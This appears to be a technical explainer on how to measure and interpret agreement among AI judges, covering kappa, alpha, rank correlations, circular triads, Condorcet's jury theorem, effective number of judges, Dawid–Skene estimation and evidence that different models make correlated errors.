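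Published figures show the same effect. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed on 98 percent of items, because one of them said yes every time. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for ratings that matched exactly in 78.6 percent of cases and never differed by more than a point. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures because some of its labels were almost always "no".

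Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − *D<sub>o</sub>* / *D<sub>e</sub>*.

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same answer, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from all the verdicts. For the two judges who each passed 95 answers, *D<sub>o</sub>* is 10/100. Together they gave 190 passes and 10 fails, so *D<sub>e</sub>* is 2 × 10 × 190 / (200 × 199), or 0.095, and alpha is also about −0.05.

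Alpha is more flexible than kappa. It works with any number of judges, even when some verdicts are missing, and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It can also measure how consistent one judge is across repeated runs, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) does. An alpha of 0.8 may therefore describe agreement within a panel or the consistency of a single judge.

Raw agreement and kappa are sometimes calculated from different sets of verdicts. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on the questions that Zheng and colleagues had used. Raw agreement with human labels was 79 to 85 percent, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Correcting for chance can't explain the whole gap, since 85 percent agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie,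 while kappa seems to include them.

### When the models differ widely in quality

Suppose two judges agree on which five of ten models are strong, but each orders the models within each half at random. Of the 45 possible pairs, 25 contain one strong and one weak model, and the judges always order these the same way. They agree on the other 20 pairs half the time, so agreements and disagreements cancel on average. The expected tau is 25/45, or 0.56, and the expected rho is 0.76.

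If someone then drops the five weak models and repeats the test, the expected tau is 0. The judges have not changed, but the test no longer contains any pair they can tell apart. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that when AI judges evaluate search engines, adding more systems of varied quality raises the correlation, even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

Correlation can also be low between raters who give almost identical scores, if those scores vary little from item to item. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), for example, an AI judge and human experts both gave nearly everything close to full marks on some measures.

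*Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports several measures of agreement between the same two judges, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout, which scored political answers on a five-point scale from opposed to in favour. Over 22,920 answers from ten models, their scores had a correlation of 0.63, matched exactly 49 percent of the time and came within a point of each other 81 percent of the time. A writer could fairly call this agreement poor or good, depending on the figure. The judges agreed more about the answers of the seven open-weight models than about those of the three closed ones. On the open-weight models alone, the correlation was 0.70. A wider spread of scores isn't the whole reason for the increase, because exact matches also rose, to 55 percent.

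### Single answers and whole models

Item-level agreement measures how closely judges agree on single answers, while system-level agreement measures how closely they agree on the ranking of models after averaging over many answers. System-level agreement can be nearly perfect even when item-level agreement is weak.

For example, suppose each model has a typical level that two judges both pick up, and every score also contains a deviation that is unrelated from one judge to the other. If the typical levels have a variance of 1 across models and the deviations have a variance of 9, the correlation between the judges on single answers is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If each judge averages 400 answers per model, the variance of the deviations shrinks to 9/400, and the correlation between the averages is 1/(1 + 0.0225), or 0.98.

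Someone who uses a judge to filter individual answers needs the item-level figure of 0.10, which most people would take to mean the judges are unreliable. Someone who ranks models needs the system-level figure of 0.98, which most people would take to mean they are excellent. But the "typical level" in this calculation could be quality or a shared bias, which averaging does not remove.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed closely on the order of 32 models, but that their scores for single pieces of writing correlated at only about 0.5 to 0.8. These correlations hardly changed when the researchers varied the amount of randomness used to generate the writing.

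Averaging over many comparisons does not always produce an accurate ranking. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges decide 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models, and checked the results against human votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a kappa of only 0.30 on single comparisons, yet its ranking of the models had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17. With enough comparisons, a judge will rank the models correctly if it favors the better model in each pair even slightly more often than the worse one, but not if it tends to favor the worse model in many pairs.

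### Two published cases

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, studied teams of AI agents that pool their information when some of it is false. AI judges checked which facts had survived in each team's final account. Seven set-ups had the same order by average score under all three judges compared (GPT-4o, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B), so rho was 1.00 for every pair of judges.

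Three random orders of seven set-ups would all match about once in 25 million attempts, so the agreement is almost certainly not luck. The order is also the same whichever of these judges one picks. But most of the set-ups were easy to tell apart. GPT-4o's average scores ran from 0.28 to 0.89, and only one pair of neighbours in the ranking was close, about 0.02 apart. The top set-up had access to all the true information, the next three used a new method for repairing false information, and the last three used ordinary collaboration. A rho of 1.00 on this list is therefore weak evidence of how the judges would order seven set-ups of similar quality.

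On single cases, the scores from two judges differed by 0.126 to 0.139 on average, several times the gap between the closest set-ups. The order still held because each average covered more than a thousand cases. If all three judges misread a fact in the same way, the error would not show up in any of these figures. Wan and colleagues checked for such errors separately, and GPT-4o agreed with two human annotators on 88 and 84 percent of 200 facts.

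The other case comes from Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* Ten models read academic papers and drew diagrams of the causes and effects described in them, and an AI judge scored the diagrams. To test this method, the researchers compared the scores of three judges in pairs, using 463 to 959 diagrams per pair. The correlations were 0.78 to 0.90, which the researchers say lends credibility to their judging method.

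With so many diagrams, the correlations show that the judges were not scoring arbitrarily. They were also calculated from single outputs, so averaging did not inflate them. However, the papers varied greatly in difficulty, and the models' scores fell by about half between the texts that stated their causes most explicitly and those that did so least. Two judges' scores will correlate well if both give low marks on hard papers and high marks on easy ones, even if the judges disagree about which model did better on a given paper.

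Correlation also ignores any constant difference between judges' scores. In two of the three comparisons, the judges' average scores were about 0.12 apart. That gap need not change the order of the models, but the paper's main finding depends on the scores themselves. The best model scored only 0.535 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines how much of a diagram was right with how much of the true diagram it captured. If a judge added 0.12 to every diagram's score, the correlations would stay exactly the same, but the models would look better.

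Another experiment in the paper provides stronger evidence. Saklad and colleagues gave the models the names of all the causes and effects, so that a program could score the links without an AI judge. The program's scores put 40 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the judge's scores. The comparison is not exact because the task had become easier, but the program doesn't share an AI judge's biases.

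### Few models, ties and the top places

When judges rank only a few models, their agreement can easily be high by chance. Two judges who rank three models at random will produce the same order one time in six. With five models, 12 percent of random pairs of rankings have a tau of 0.6 or more. With nine models, less than 1 percent have a tau of 0.67 or more.

Even weak agreement can beat chance, though, so it is more useful to estimate how much the figure would change with a different set of questions. An analyst can do this by drawing many new samples from the existing questions, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the figure for each. Han and Kim did so for the median tau of their five judges, which was 0.67, and got a 95 percent interval of 0.56 to 0.72.

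With nine models, each reversed pair changes tau by 0.056, so a tau of 0.89 and a tau of 0.67 differ by only four pairs. Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with the human votes as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell inside the simulated range. A ranking of nine models therefore could not show whether a judge's disagreements were random or followed a pattern.

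Ties cause a different problem. If one judge ranks the models A, B, C and another puts A first with B and C level, two pairs match and the third is neither alike nor opposed. Dividing by all three pairs gives a tau of 0.67, known as tau-a. The more common tau-b replaces the number of pairs, *P*, with

√((*P* − *T*<sub>1</sub>)(*P* − *T*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *T*<sub>1</sub> and *T*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers of pairs that each judge tied. Here that is √(3 × 2), and tau-b is 0.82. Ties are common when judges use five-point scales, so a report should name the version it uses. Rho and W need corrections as well. *GYROval* uses a corrected W because ties turned up in every one of its analyses.

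Averages over many questions almost never tie, so tau counts even very small differences in score. If another judge reversed the two nearly tied leaders of FACTS Grounding, tau would fall by as much as if the judge had reversed two adjacent models with a real gap between them.

Tau also weights every place in the ranking equally. Among ten models, swapping the top two lowers tau from 1 to 0.96, and so does swapping the bottom two. Most readers of a leaderboard care far more about the top. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* cites an argument by Clarke and Dietz that tau is less informative about progress at the top of a ranking, and that AI judges do not reliably identify the best search systems.

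Some statistics give more weight to the top of the ranking. Average-precision correlation, which Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson introduced in 2008 for comparing search engines, is based on the share of models above each model in one ranking that are also above it in the other. Swapping the top two of ten models lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.78, while swapping the bottom two lowers it only to 0.98.

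### When one judge contradicts itself

A single judge that compares answers two at a time can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a pattern called a circular triad. A panel's majorities can form the same kind of cycle.

Counting circular triads takes only each item's number of wins. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the number of comparisons that item *i* won, the number of circular triads among *n* items is

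*T* = *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 − Σ*s<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>* − 1)/2.

For three answers, *T* is 1 if they form a cycle, with one win each, and 0 if they have 2, 1 and 0 wins. The coefficient of consistency, written zeta, is 1 − *T*/*T*<sub>max</sub>, where *T*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible number of circular triads among *n* items. Kendall and Babington Smith introduced it in 1940 to assess human judges. For long lists, a zeta of 0.8 means that about one trio in twenty is circular.

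Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish this internal consistency from stability, which is whether a judge produces the same ranking when it repeats the whole procedure. A judge could be consistent but unstable if it invented a random order at the start of each run and stuck to it. It could also give the same contradictory answers in every run, which would make its ranking stable even though its answers are inconsistent.

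The researchers tested three small open models, from the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families, on ranking homeless households by vulnerability and emergency patients by urgency. They used four sets of 325 to 698 cases each. Each model compared a random 40 percent of the pairs in a set, and an algorithm turned the results into a ranking. The researchers then repeated this with a fresh sample of pairs and measured stability as the tau between the two rankings.

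On all four sets, Llama had the highest zeta and Qwen had the highest tau. On the 698 families, Llama had a zeta of 0.87 and a tau of 0.88, while Qwen had a zeta of 0.79 and a tau of 0.93. Someone who checked only one statistic would therefore have picked a different model depending on the statistic. The contrast is smaller on two of the other sets, where the highest tau was less than 0.002 above the next highest.

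A low tau and a low zeta also need different remedies. In a simulation with 30 items, the average estimate of zeta stayed near 0.86 however many pairs the team sampled. The tau between runs was only about 0.55 when they sampled a fifth of the pairs, but it rose steadily as they added more. If zeta is high and tau is low, the judge probably needs to make more comparisons, but more comparisons won't remove the contradictions behind a low zeta.

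Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of circular triads stayed roughly constant as the number of cases grew. This would be expected with any judge, because they drew their smaller sets at random from the large ones, and a random subset has on average the same share of circular triads as the full set. The constant share is therefore no evidence against a Bradley–Terry model, in which mistakes are concentrated among close cases. They conclude that the judges' errors don't follow that pattern, since the share falls as the number of items grows in a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items.

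Neither measure can detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias, such as one that always prefers the longer answer.

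## What can be inferred from agreement without knowing the truth

Disagreement between judges is easier to interpret than agreement. If two models differ in quality and two judges rank them in opposite orders, one of the judges must be wrong. If the judges rank them in the same order, they may both be right or both be wrong.

### What disagreement proves

Two judges' rankings put a lower bound on their combined error, even when the true order is unknown. Kendall distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between the two rankings can't exceed the sum of their distances from the true order. If the judges differ on 20 percent of pairs, which is a tau of 0.6, their error rates must add up to at least 20 percent, so at least one of them is wrong on 10 percent of pairs or more.

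The bound ignores the pairs that both judges get wrong. Including them gives an exact formula:

average error of the two judges = (share of pairs they order differently) / 2 + (share of pairs both get wrong).

We can tell from the rankings how many pairs two judges order differently, but not how many they both get wrong. Two judges who differ on 20 percent of pairs could have an average error anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. For two judges with identical rankings, the range is 0 to 100 percent.

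The same reasoning applies to a whole panel. In the running example, Kemeny's order has the smallest possible total distance from the five rankings, which is four, so at least four of the 15 pairwise verdicts are wrong whatever the true order is. If the true order is C, B, A, then 11 of them are wrong.

### The same agreement from quality and from bias

Agreement gives no matching guarantee of accuracy. To see why, take a judge's score again as the sum of quality, shared bias and private noise, meaning the judge's own random error. Suppose that these three parts vary independently from answer to answer, and that each judge's scores have a variance of 1. Two judges' scores have quality and shared bias in common, so the correlation between them is the variance of quality plus the variance of shared bias. Here are two panels with the same correlation:

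| | Quality panel | Bias panel |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of quality | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Variance of shared bias | 0 | 0.6 |
| Variance of private noise | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correlation between two judges | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Correlation of one judge with quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Correlation of the mean of nine judges with quality | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Averaging *k* judges divides the variance of the noise by *k* and leaves the rest alone, so the correlation between the average score and quality is

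√(*V<sub>quality</sub>* / (*V<sub>quality</sub>* + *V<sub>bias</sub>* + *V<sub>noise</sub>*/*k*)).

As the number of judges grows, this approaches 1 for the quality panel but only 0.5 for the bias panel. If the three parts are normally distributed, the average of nine judges orders 95 percent of answer pairs correctly for the quality panel and 66 percent for the bias panel.

With normal distributions, the two panels' scores also have exactly the same distribution, so tau, rho, W and alpha would be the same for both, apart from chance. Collecting more scores would not help to tell the panels apart. That requires information from outside the scores, such as trusted labels or a test that varies the suspected source of bias while keeping quality fixed. Length is an obvious possible source, and *CARE* (2026) lists verbosity and formality as hidden factors that can affect every judge on a panel.

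The agreement between judges limits how good a single judge can be. In this model, a judge's correlation with quality can't exceed the square root of its correlation with the other judges. If the correlation between judges is 0.8, a judge's correlation with quality is at most 0.89. If it is 0.2, the maximum is 0.45.

But judges who agree weakly can still be accurate when averaged. Suppose quality has a variance of 0.2, noise has a variance of 0.8, and there is no shared bias. Two judges then correlate at only 0.2, but the average of nine correlates with quality at 0.83, and the average of 25 at 0.93. Both are far above the bias panel's 0.49.

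### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 is the classic argument for pooling weak judges that give right-or-wrong verdicts. Suppose an odd number of judges choose between two options, each is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and their errors are independent. The majority's chance of being right then rises toward certainty as the number of judges grows.

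With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). If each judge is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. With nine such judges, this rises to 90 percent. The theorem also implies that adding judges makes the majority less accurate when each judge is right less than half the time. If each is right 40 percent of the time, a majority of nine is right 27 percent of the time.

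Independence is the condition that is difficult to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* warns that voters don't necessarily err independently just because they don't influence each other. They may make the same errors because they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same concepts. AI judges that never see each other's verdicts still read the same answer, often under the same instructions, and their training data overlap.

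One way to keep using the theorem is to assume that judges err independently only once the common causes of their errors are fixed. For example, they might err independently among questions where a wrong answer sounds confident. But the theorem then requires every judge to be right more often than wrong on those questions too, and most of them may accept a confident wrong answer. The encyclopedia calls this a tension between independence and competence, because independence is plausible only if the circumstances are described in detail, while competence is plausible only on average over many circumstances.

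Suppose 80 percent of questions are straightforward, and each judge is right on 80 percent of them. The other 20 percent are misleading, and each judge is right on only 30 percent of those. Within each group, the judges' errors are independent. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but a majority of nine is now right 80 percent of the time instead of 90 percent. Adding judges doesn't help, because a large panel gets nearly all the straightforward questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong.

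Two judges on this panel give the same verdict 66 percent of the time. The panel is less accurate than one whose judges are each right on 70 percent of every kind of question, even though two judges on that second panel agree only 58 percent of the time.

### Why a sound panel often looks divided

Users may also see disagreement as a sign of a bad panel, even when the judges are exactly as Condorcet assumed. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out how often such a panel splits, meaning that at least two judges vote on each side. For *k* judges, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the probability is

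1 − *q*<sup>*k*−1</sup>(*kp* + *q*) − *p*<sup>*k*−1</sup>(*kq* + *p*).

For nine judges who are each right 70 percent of the time, this comes to 80 percent. Even 20 judges who are each right 90 percent of the time split on about 61 percent of questions, although their majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time.

As a panel grows, both a split and a correct majority become nearly certain. In a large panel, a split is the more likely of the two if the judges' accuracy is below 80 percent, and the less likely if it is above. Each extra judge multiplies the chance of a near-unanimous vote by roughly *p*, the chance that a judge is right, and the chance of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(*pq*), where *q* = 1 − *p*. The two factors are equal at *p* = 0.8. Below that, near-unanimous votes become rare faster than wrong majorities do. With judges who are right 70 percent of the time, a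 split first becomes more likely than a correct majority at 14 judges.

The size of the majority still indicates how likely it is to be right. If the judges are independent and each is right with probability *p* and wrong with probability *q*, the odds that the majority is right are *p*/*q* raised to the power of its lead in votes. At 70 percent accuracy, a 5–4 majority is right 70 percent of the time, the same as a single judge, while a 9–0 majority is right 99.95 percent of the time. On the panel that also faces misleading questions, a unanimous verdict from nine judges is right only 93 percent of the time.

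The formula for a split gives the same result if *p* and *q* are swapped, so judges who are right 30 percent of the time split exactly as often as judges who are right 70 percent of the time. A user can't tell from the pattern of votes which kind of panel produced it.

Sasahara and colleagues suggest using the formula to look for shared errors. If a panel splits less often than independent judges of the same accuracy would, its errors may be correlated. In their simulation of 14 judges who were right 70 percent of the time, independent judges split on about 95 percent of questions, while strongly correlated judges split on 63 percent. The correlated judges were unanimously wrong on about one question in 66, compared with one in 20 million for the independent judges.

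This check has to be adjusted for question difficulty, because a mixture of easy and hard questions also makes splits rarer. Correlation doesn't always reduce splits, either. Sasahara and colleagues construct a panel of four positively correlated judges that splits 40 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent if the judges were independent. The check also requires an estimate of the judges' accuracy, which usually means having some trusted labels.

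Asking one model the same question many times, with the prompt and settings fixed, is an easy way to get independent votes on that question. But if the model is wrong more often than right on the question, adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Consistent verdicts can also hide a bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges in production use that scored above 0.95 for consistency between repeated runs but also above 0.10 for position bias, a level they call severe.

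### The effective number of judges

Between the extremes of independent errors and identical errors, it helps to have a measure of how much a panel is worth. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is *r*. The average of *k* judges then has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*.

The average of *n* judges with independent errors would have an error variance of σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

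*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

| Correlation of errors, *r* | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | Ceiling, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/*r*, however many join the panel, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. When *r* is 0.4, nine judges carry about as much information as two independent ones, and adding 91 more raises the effective number by less than 0.5. The panel that Kohli measured had an average correlation of 0.39.

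The formula uses the correlation between the judges' *errors*, not between their scores. In both nine-judge panels above, scores correlate at 0.8. On the quality panel the errors are only private noise, so *r* is 0 and the effective number is nine. On the bias panel the errors consist of shared bias and noise, so *r* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and the effective number is 1.3. Putting 0.8 into the formula would give 1.2 for both panels, which is far too low for the quality panel. To calculate errors, Kohli had to compare every verdict with a trusted label, which was the majority choice of 100 human annotators.

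The effective number describes how precise an average is, and it can mislead about majority votes. On the panel that faces misleading questions, *r* is 0.19, so the effective number cannot exceed about 5.2. Five independent judges with 70 percent accuracy would reach 84 percent by majority vote, but that panel never gets much above 80 percent, however many judges it has. Correlation can also make a majority vote more accurate. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, three judges are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors correlate at about 0.52. All three are right on half the questions, exactly two on 30 percent, and none on 20 percent. The majority is therefore right 80 percent of the time, slightly more than the 78 percent for three independent judges, although the effective number is only 1.5. The correlated judges do better because their errors are concentrated on questions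 the majority would get wrong anyway.

### Estimating error rates from votes alone

Under some assumptions, the votes alone are enough to estimate how accurate each judge is. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the best-known method for doing this. It was developed for medical records, where several observers may report the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer.

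The method estimates a confusion matrix for each judge, a table of how often the judge returns each verdict for each true label. It typically starts by treating the majority verdict on each item as true and calculating each judge's error rates from those verdicts. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item, giving more weight to judges that seem more accurate. It repeats the two steps, using the new probabilities to update the error rates, until the numbers barely change.

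This may look circular, but three judges are enough to show why it can work. Suppose each judge is as accurate on good answers as on bad ones, and their errors are independent. Let *a* = 2*p* − 1 be a judge's skill, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two judges, twice their rate of agreement minus 1 then equals the product of their skills. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of items, judges 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and judges 2 and 3 on 62 percent, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. So

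*a*<sub>1</sub>² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

Judge 1's skill is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90 percent. The same calculation, which uses no true labels, gives 80 percent for judge 2 and 70 percent for judge 3.

Agreement rates alone can't show whether the judges are better or worse than chance. Judges with accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent would agree at the same rates as judges with accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, so the analyst has to assume that most of the judges are better than chance. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) proves that, for any number of judges, the covariances between their verdicts are enough to rank them by accuracy, except that the whole ranking could be upside down. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked Predictions* (2018) extends the approach to judges who return rankings.

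At first, nobody understood whether votes determine the error rates that the 1979 method estimates, or whether its repeated steps converge, according to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021). *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes later proofs that votes can determine the error rates, but adds that the quality of the solution the original algorithm reaches is still hard to characterise in general.

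*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets out three assumptions. Each judge behaves the same way throughout, the judges' errors are independent given the true label, and a judge's verdict depends on the item only through that label. Under the third assumption, a judge is equally likely to catch any bad answer. Bias shared among the judges violates the second and third assumptions.

Suppose the three judges respond to length instead of quality. They vote for the longer answer 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time, and the longer answer is the better one in 60 percent of comparisons. The judges agree with each other on 74, 66 and 62 percent of items, as before. The method therefore returns accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent, but these measure how often the judges pick the longer answer. They pick the better answer 58, 56 and 54 percent of the time. The method recovers whatever hidden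 label best explains the agreement between judges, and we have to assume that this label is quality.

Near-copies cause another kind of failure. If two identical judges are right 70 percent of the time and an unrelated judge is right 90 percent of the time, the copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the better judge on 66 percent of items. The three-judge calculation then estimates the copies' accuracy at 100 percent and the better judge's at 66 percent. An analyst who weighted the judges by these estimates would give each copy more influence than the better judge.

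Adding more judges does not necessarily fix this. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proved that a method that assumes the judges are independent can keep getting a fixed share of answers wrong no matter how many judges vote, even if each judge alone is better than chance.

### Recovering the ranking of models

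People who only want to rank models need less information, because they don't have to know which individual verdicts were right. In *LLMs Judging LLMs*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) asked when judges' scores determine the true ranking of models, given unlimited questions but no trusted labels.

With two grades, pass and fail, one mediocre judge can be enough. Suppose the judge passes a share *s* of good answers and a smaller share *f* of bad ones. If a model gives good answers a share *g* of the time, its pass rate is

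*f* + (*s* − *f*)*g*.

If a judge passes good answers more often than bad ones (*s* is greater than *f*), a better model always has a higher pass rate. For example, if a judge passes 90 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones, a model with 70 percent good answers has a pass rate of 75 percent. A model with 60 percent good answers has a pass rate of 70 percent. The gap between the models shrinks from ten points to five, but their order is right.

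This works only if *s* and *f* are the same for every model, a condition Vossler and colleagues call constancy. Suppose the weaker model writes long, confident answers, and the judge passes 60 percent of its bad answers instead of 40. Its pass rate rises to 78 percent, above the better model's. If other judges have the same weakness, they will all rank the models in the wrong order, and no one will be able to tell from their scores.

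Vossler and colleagues also considered judges that treat every model alike except themselves. With two possible grades, the scores still determine the true ranking if there are at least two judges and at least four models, and each judge is better than chance.

With three or more grades, even perfect constancy is not enough. Suppose a judge marks answers wrong (1 point), partly right (2 points) or right (3 points), and two models receive these marks:

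| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.6 |
| Model Y | 60% | 10% | 30% | 1.7 |

If the judge is perfect, Y is better. But suppose the judge is harsh and marks half of all partly right answers as wrong for both models. Then X's answers were actually 10 percent wrong, 80 percent partly right and 10 percent right, for an average of 2.0. Y's were 50, 20 and 30 percent, for an average of 1.8. In that case X is better, and the marks are just as consistent with a harsh judge as with a perfect one.

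Vossler and colleagues proved that some rankings stay undetermined in this way no matter how many judges there are. Their proof uses only how often each judge gives each mark to each model. Dawid and Skene's method also uses which judges agreed on the same answer. It can sometimes settle such cases, but only by assuming that the judges' errors are independent.

Some three-grade rankings are still useful despite the proof. If one model gets mostly top marks and another mostly bottom marks, no plausible judge would reverse their order. To test how fragile a ranking is, Vossler and colleagues recalculate it under increasingly severe departures from constancy and check whether the order changes.

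They tested this on five benchmarks. For three of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, deliberately chosen as imperfect judges, judged 19 models. Even under severe departures, the rankings correlated above 0.95 with the original ones on GPQA (multiple-choice science questions), MT-Bench and SummEval (summarisation). The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics problems) and 0.77 on MMLU Pro (general knowledge).

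A ranking that stays stable under this check isn't necessarily more accurate. The method's ranking on MMLU Pro was the least stable of the five, but its correlation with the true ranking was 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the stable SummEval ranking. The check is more useful for showing how uncertain a ranking is. On GPQA, ordinary 95 percent intervals, calculated by resampling the questions, contained the true rank for only 56 percent of the models. Intervals that also allowed for unknown judge errors contained it for 89 percent. On Omni-MATH the figures were 37 and 74 percent, so even the wider intervals were too narrow there.

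### When disagreement matches the error rate

In one well-studied case, the rate at which two systems disagree can be used to estimate how often they are wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of image classifiers with the same design on the same pictures, changing only random details such as the order of the training examples. They counted how often the two classifiers gave different labels to new pictures. If each classifier is wrong at rate ε, the disagreement rate could be anything from 0, if they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, if they are never wrong on the same picture. In practice it was close to ε. On one set of photographs, classifiers with different random starting points disagreed on 31 percent of pictures and were wrong on 34 percent.

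The explanation is that the classifiers are calibrated as a group. A very large group of such classifiers is calibrated if, among pictures that 80 percent of them label "cat", 80 percent really are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and label. Suppose there are two possible labels and a share *q* of classifiers choose the first for each picture in a set. Two random classifiers disagree on a share 2*q*(1 − *q*) of these pictures. If the group is calibrated, the first label is correct for a share *q* of them, so a random classifier is also wrong on a share 2*q*(1 − *q*). The correct labels are therefore like those of one more classifier, and a classifier disagrees with them as often as it disagrees with another member of the group.

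With two labels, this happens only if the classifiers share exactly half their mistakes. For an error rate of 30 percent:

| How the errors are related | Both wrong | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9% | 42% |
| Calibrated group | 15% | 30% |
| Identical | 30% | 0% |

So even Condorcet's ideal panel would fail this test. Anyone who read its disagreement rate as its error rate would overestimate its errors. When judges share a strong bias, the same reading underestimates their errors. Suppose each judge independently has a 90 percent chance of choosing the longer answer in every comparison, and the longer answer is better in 60 percent of them. Two judges then disagree in only 18 percent of comparisons, but each is wrong in 42 percent.

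The mathematics allows for any source of randomness, including repeated samples from a single model, so it could apply to an AI judge asked the same question twice. The judge would have to be calibrated, meaning that among cases where it picks answer A in 80 percent of repeats, A is better 80 percent of the time. A panel of judges from different companies is less like the original experiment, because its members are not random products of one training procedure.

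Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that checking whether a group is calibrated requires labelled data, which defeats the purpose of the method. They thought it reasonable to assume calibration when the new data resemble the training data. But Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration got worse as the classifiers disagreed more, even on data like the training set. The estimate is therefore least reliable where disagreement is high, which is where a user most needs to know the error rate.

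## Experiments scored against known answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to mark each verdict right or wrong and see how often real judges fail on the same items. Several teams have done this since 2025. They found far more overlap than independent errors would produce, but they disagree about the cause.

### The same wrong answers

The largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used models' recorded answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The one run by the model-sharing site Hugging Face covered 349 models answering 12,032 questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models answering 14,042 questions.

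For each pair of models, the team kept only the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option. This excluded the agreement that two good models would show by both being right. HELM's questions have four options, so two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match 33 percent of the time. The average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, pairs would match 13 percent of the time by chance, and the average pair matched 42 percent of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance would predict.

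These chance figures assume that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers try to include plausible wrong answers, and two unrelated models that make the same common mistake will pick the same one. Some of the excess agreement may therefore come from the questions, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. But the questions can hardly explain the most extreme pairs. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed.

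The team then used a regression to find which pairs matched most. On HELM, two models from different companies matched 60 percent of the time if both had average accuracy. The estimate rose to 74 percent if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, and fell to 52 percent if both were one standard deviation less accurate. Coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture added 8.

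So choosing judges from different companies, as Verga and colleagues did, removes only a small part of the overlap, and choosing the strongest model from each company adds to it. Strong models still make fewer errors in total, which can matter more than the overlap. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers who used the latest models from several companies hired better applicants than those who used a random mix, even though the latest models' ratings were more alike.

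### When one model marks the others

Kim and colleagues also used one model at a time to judge all the others, marking an answer correct whenever it matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

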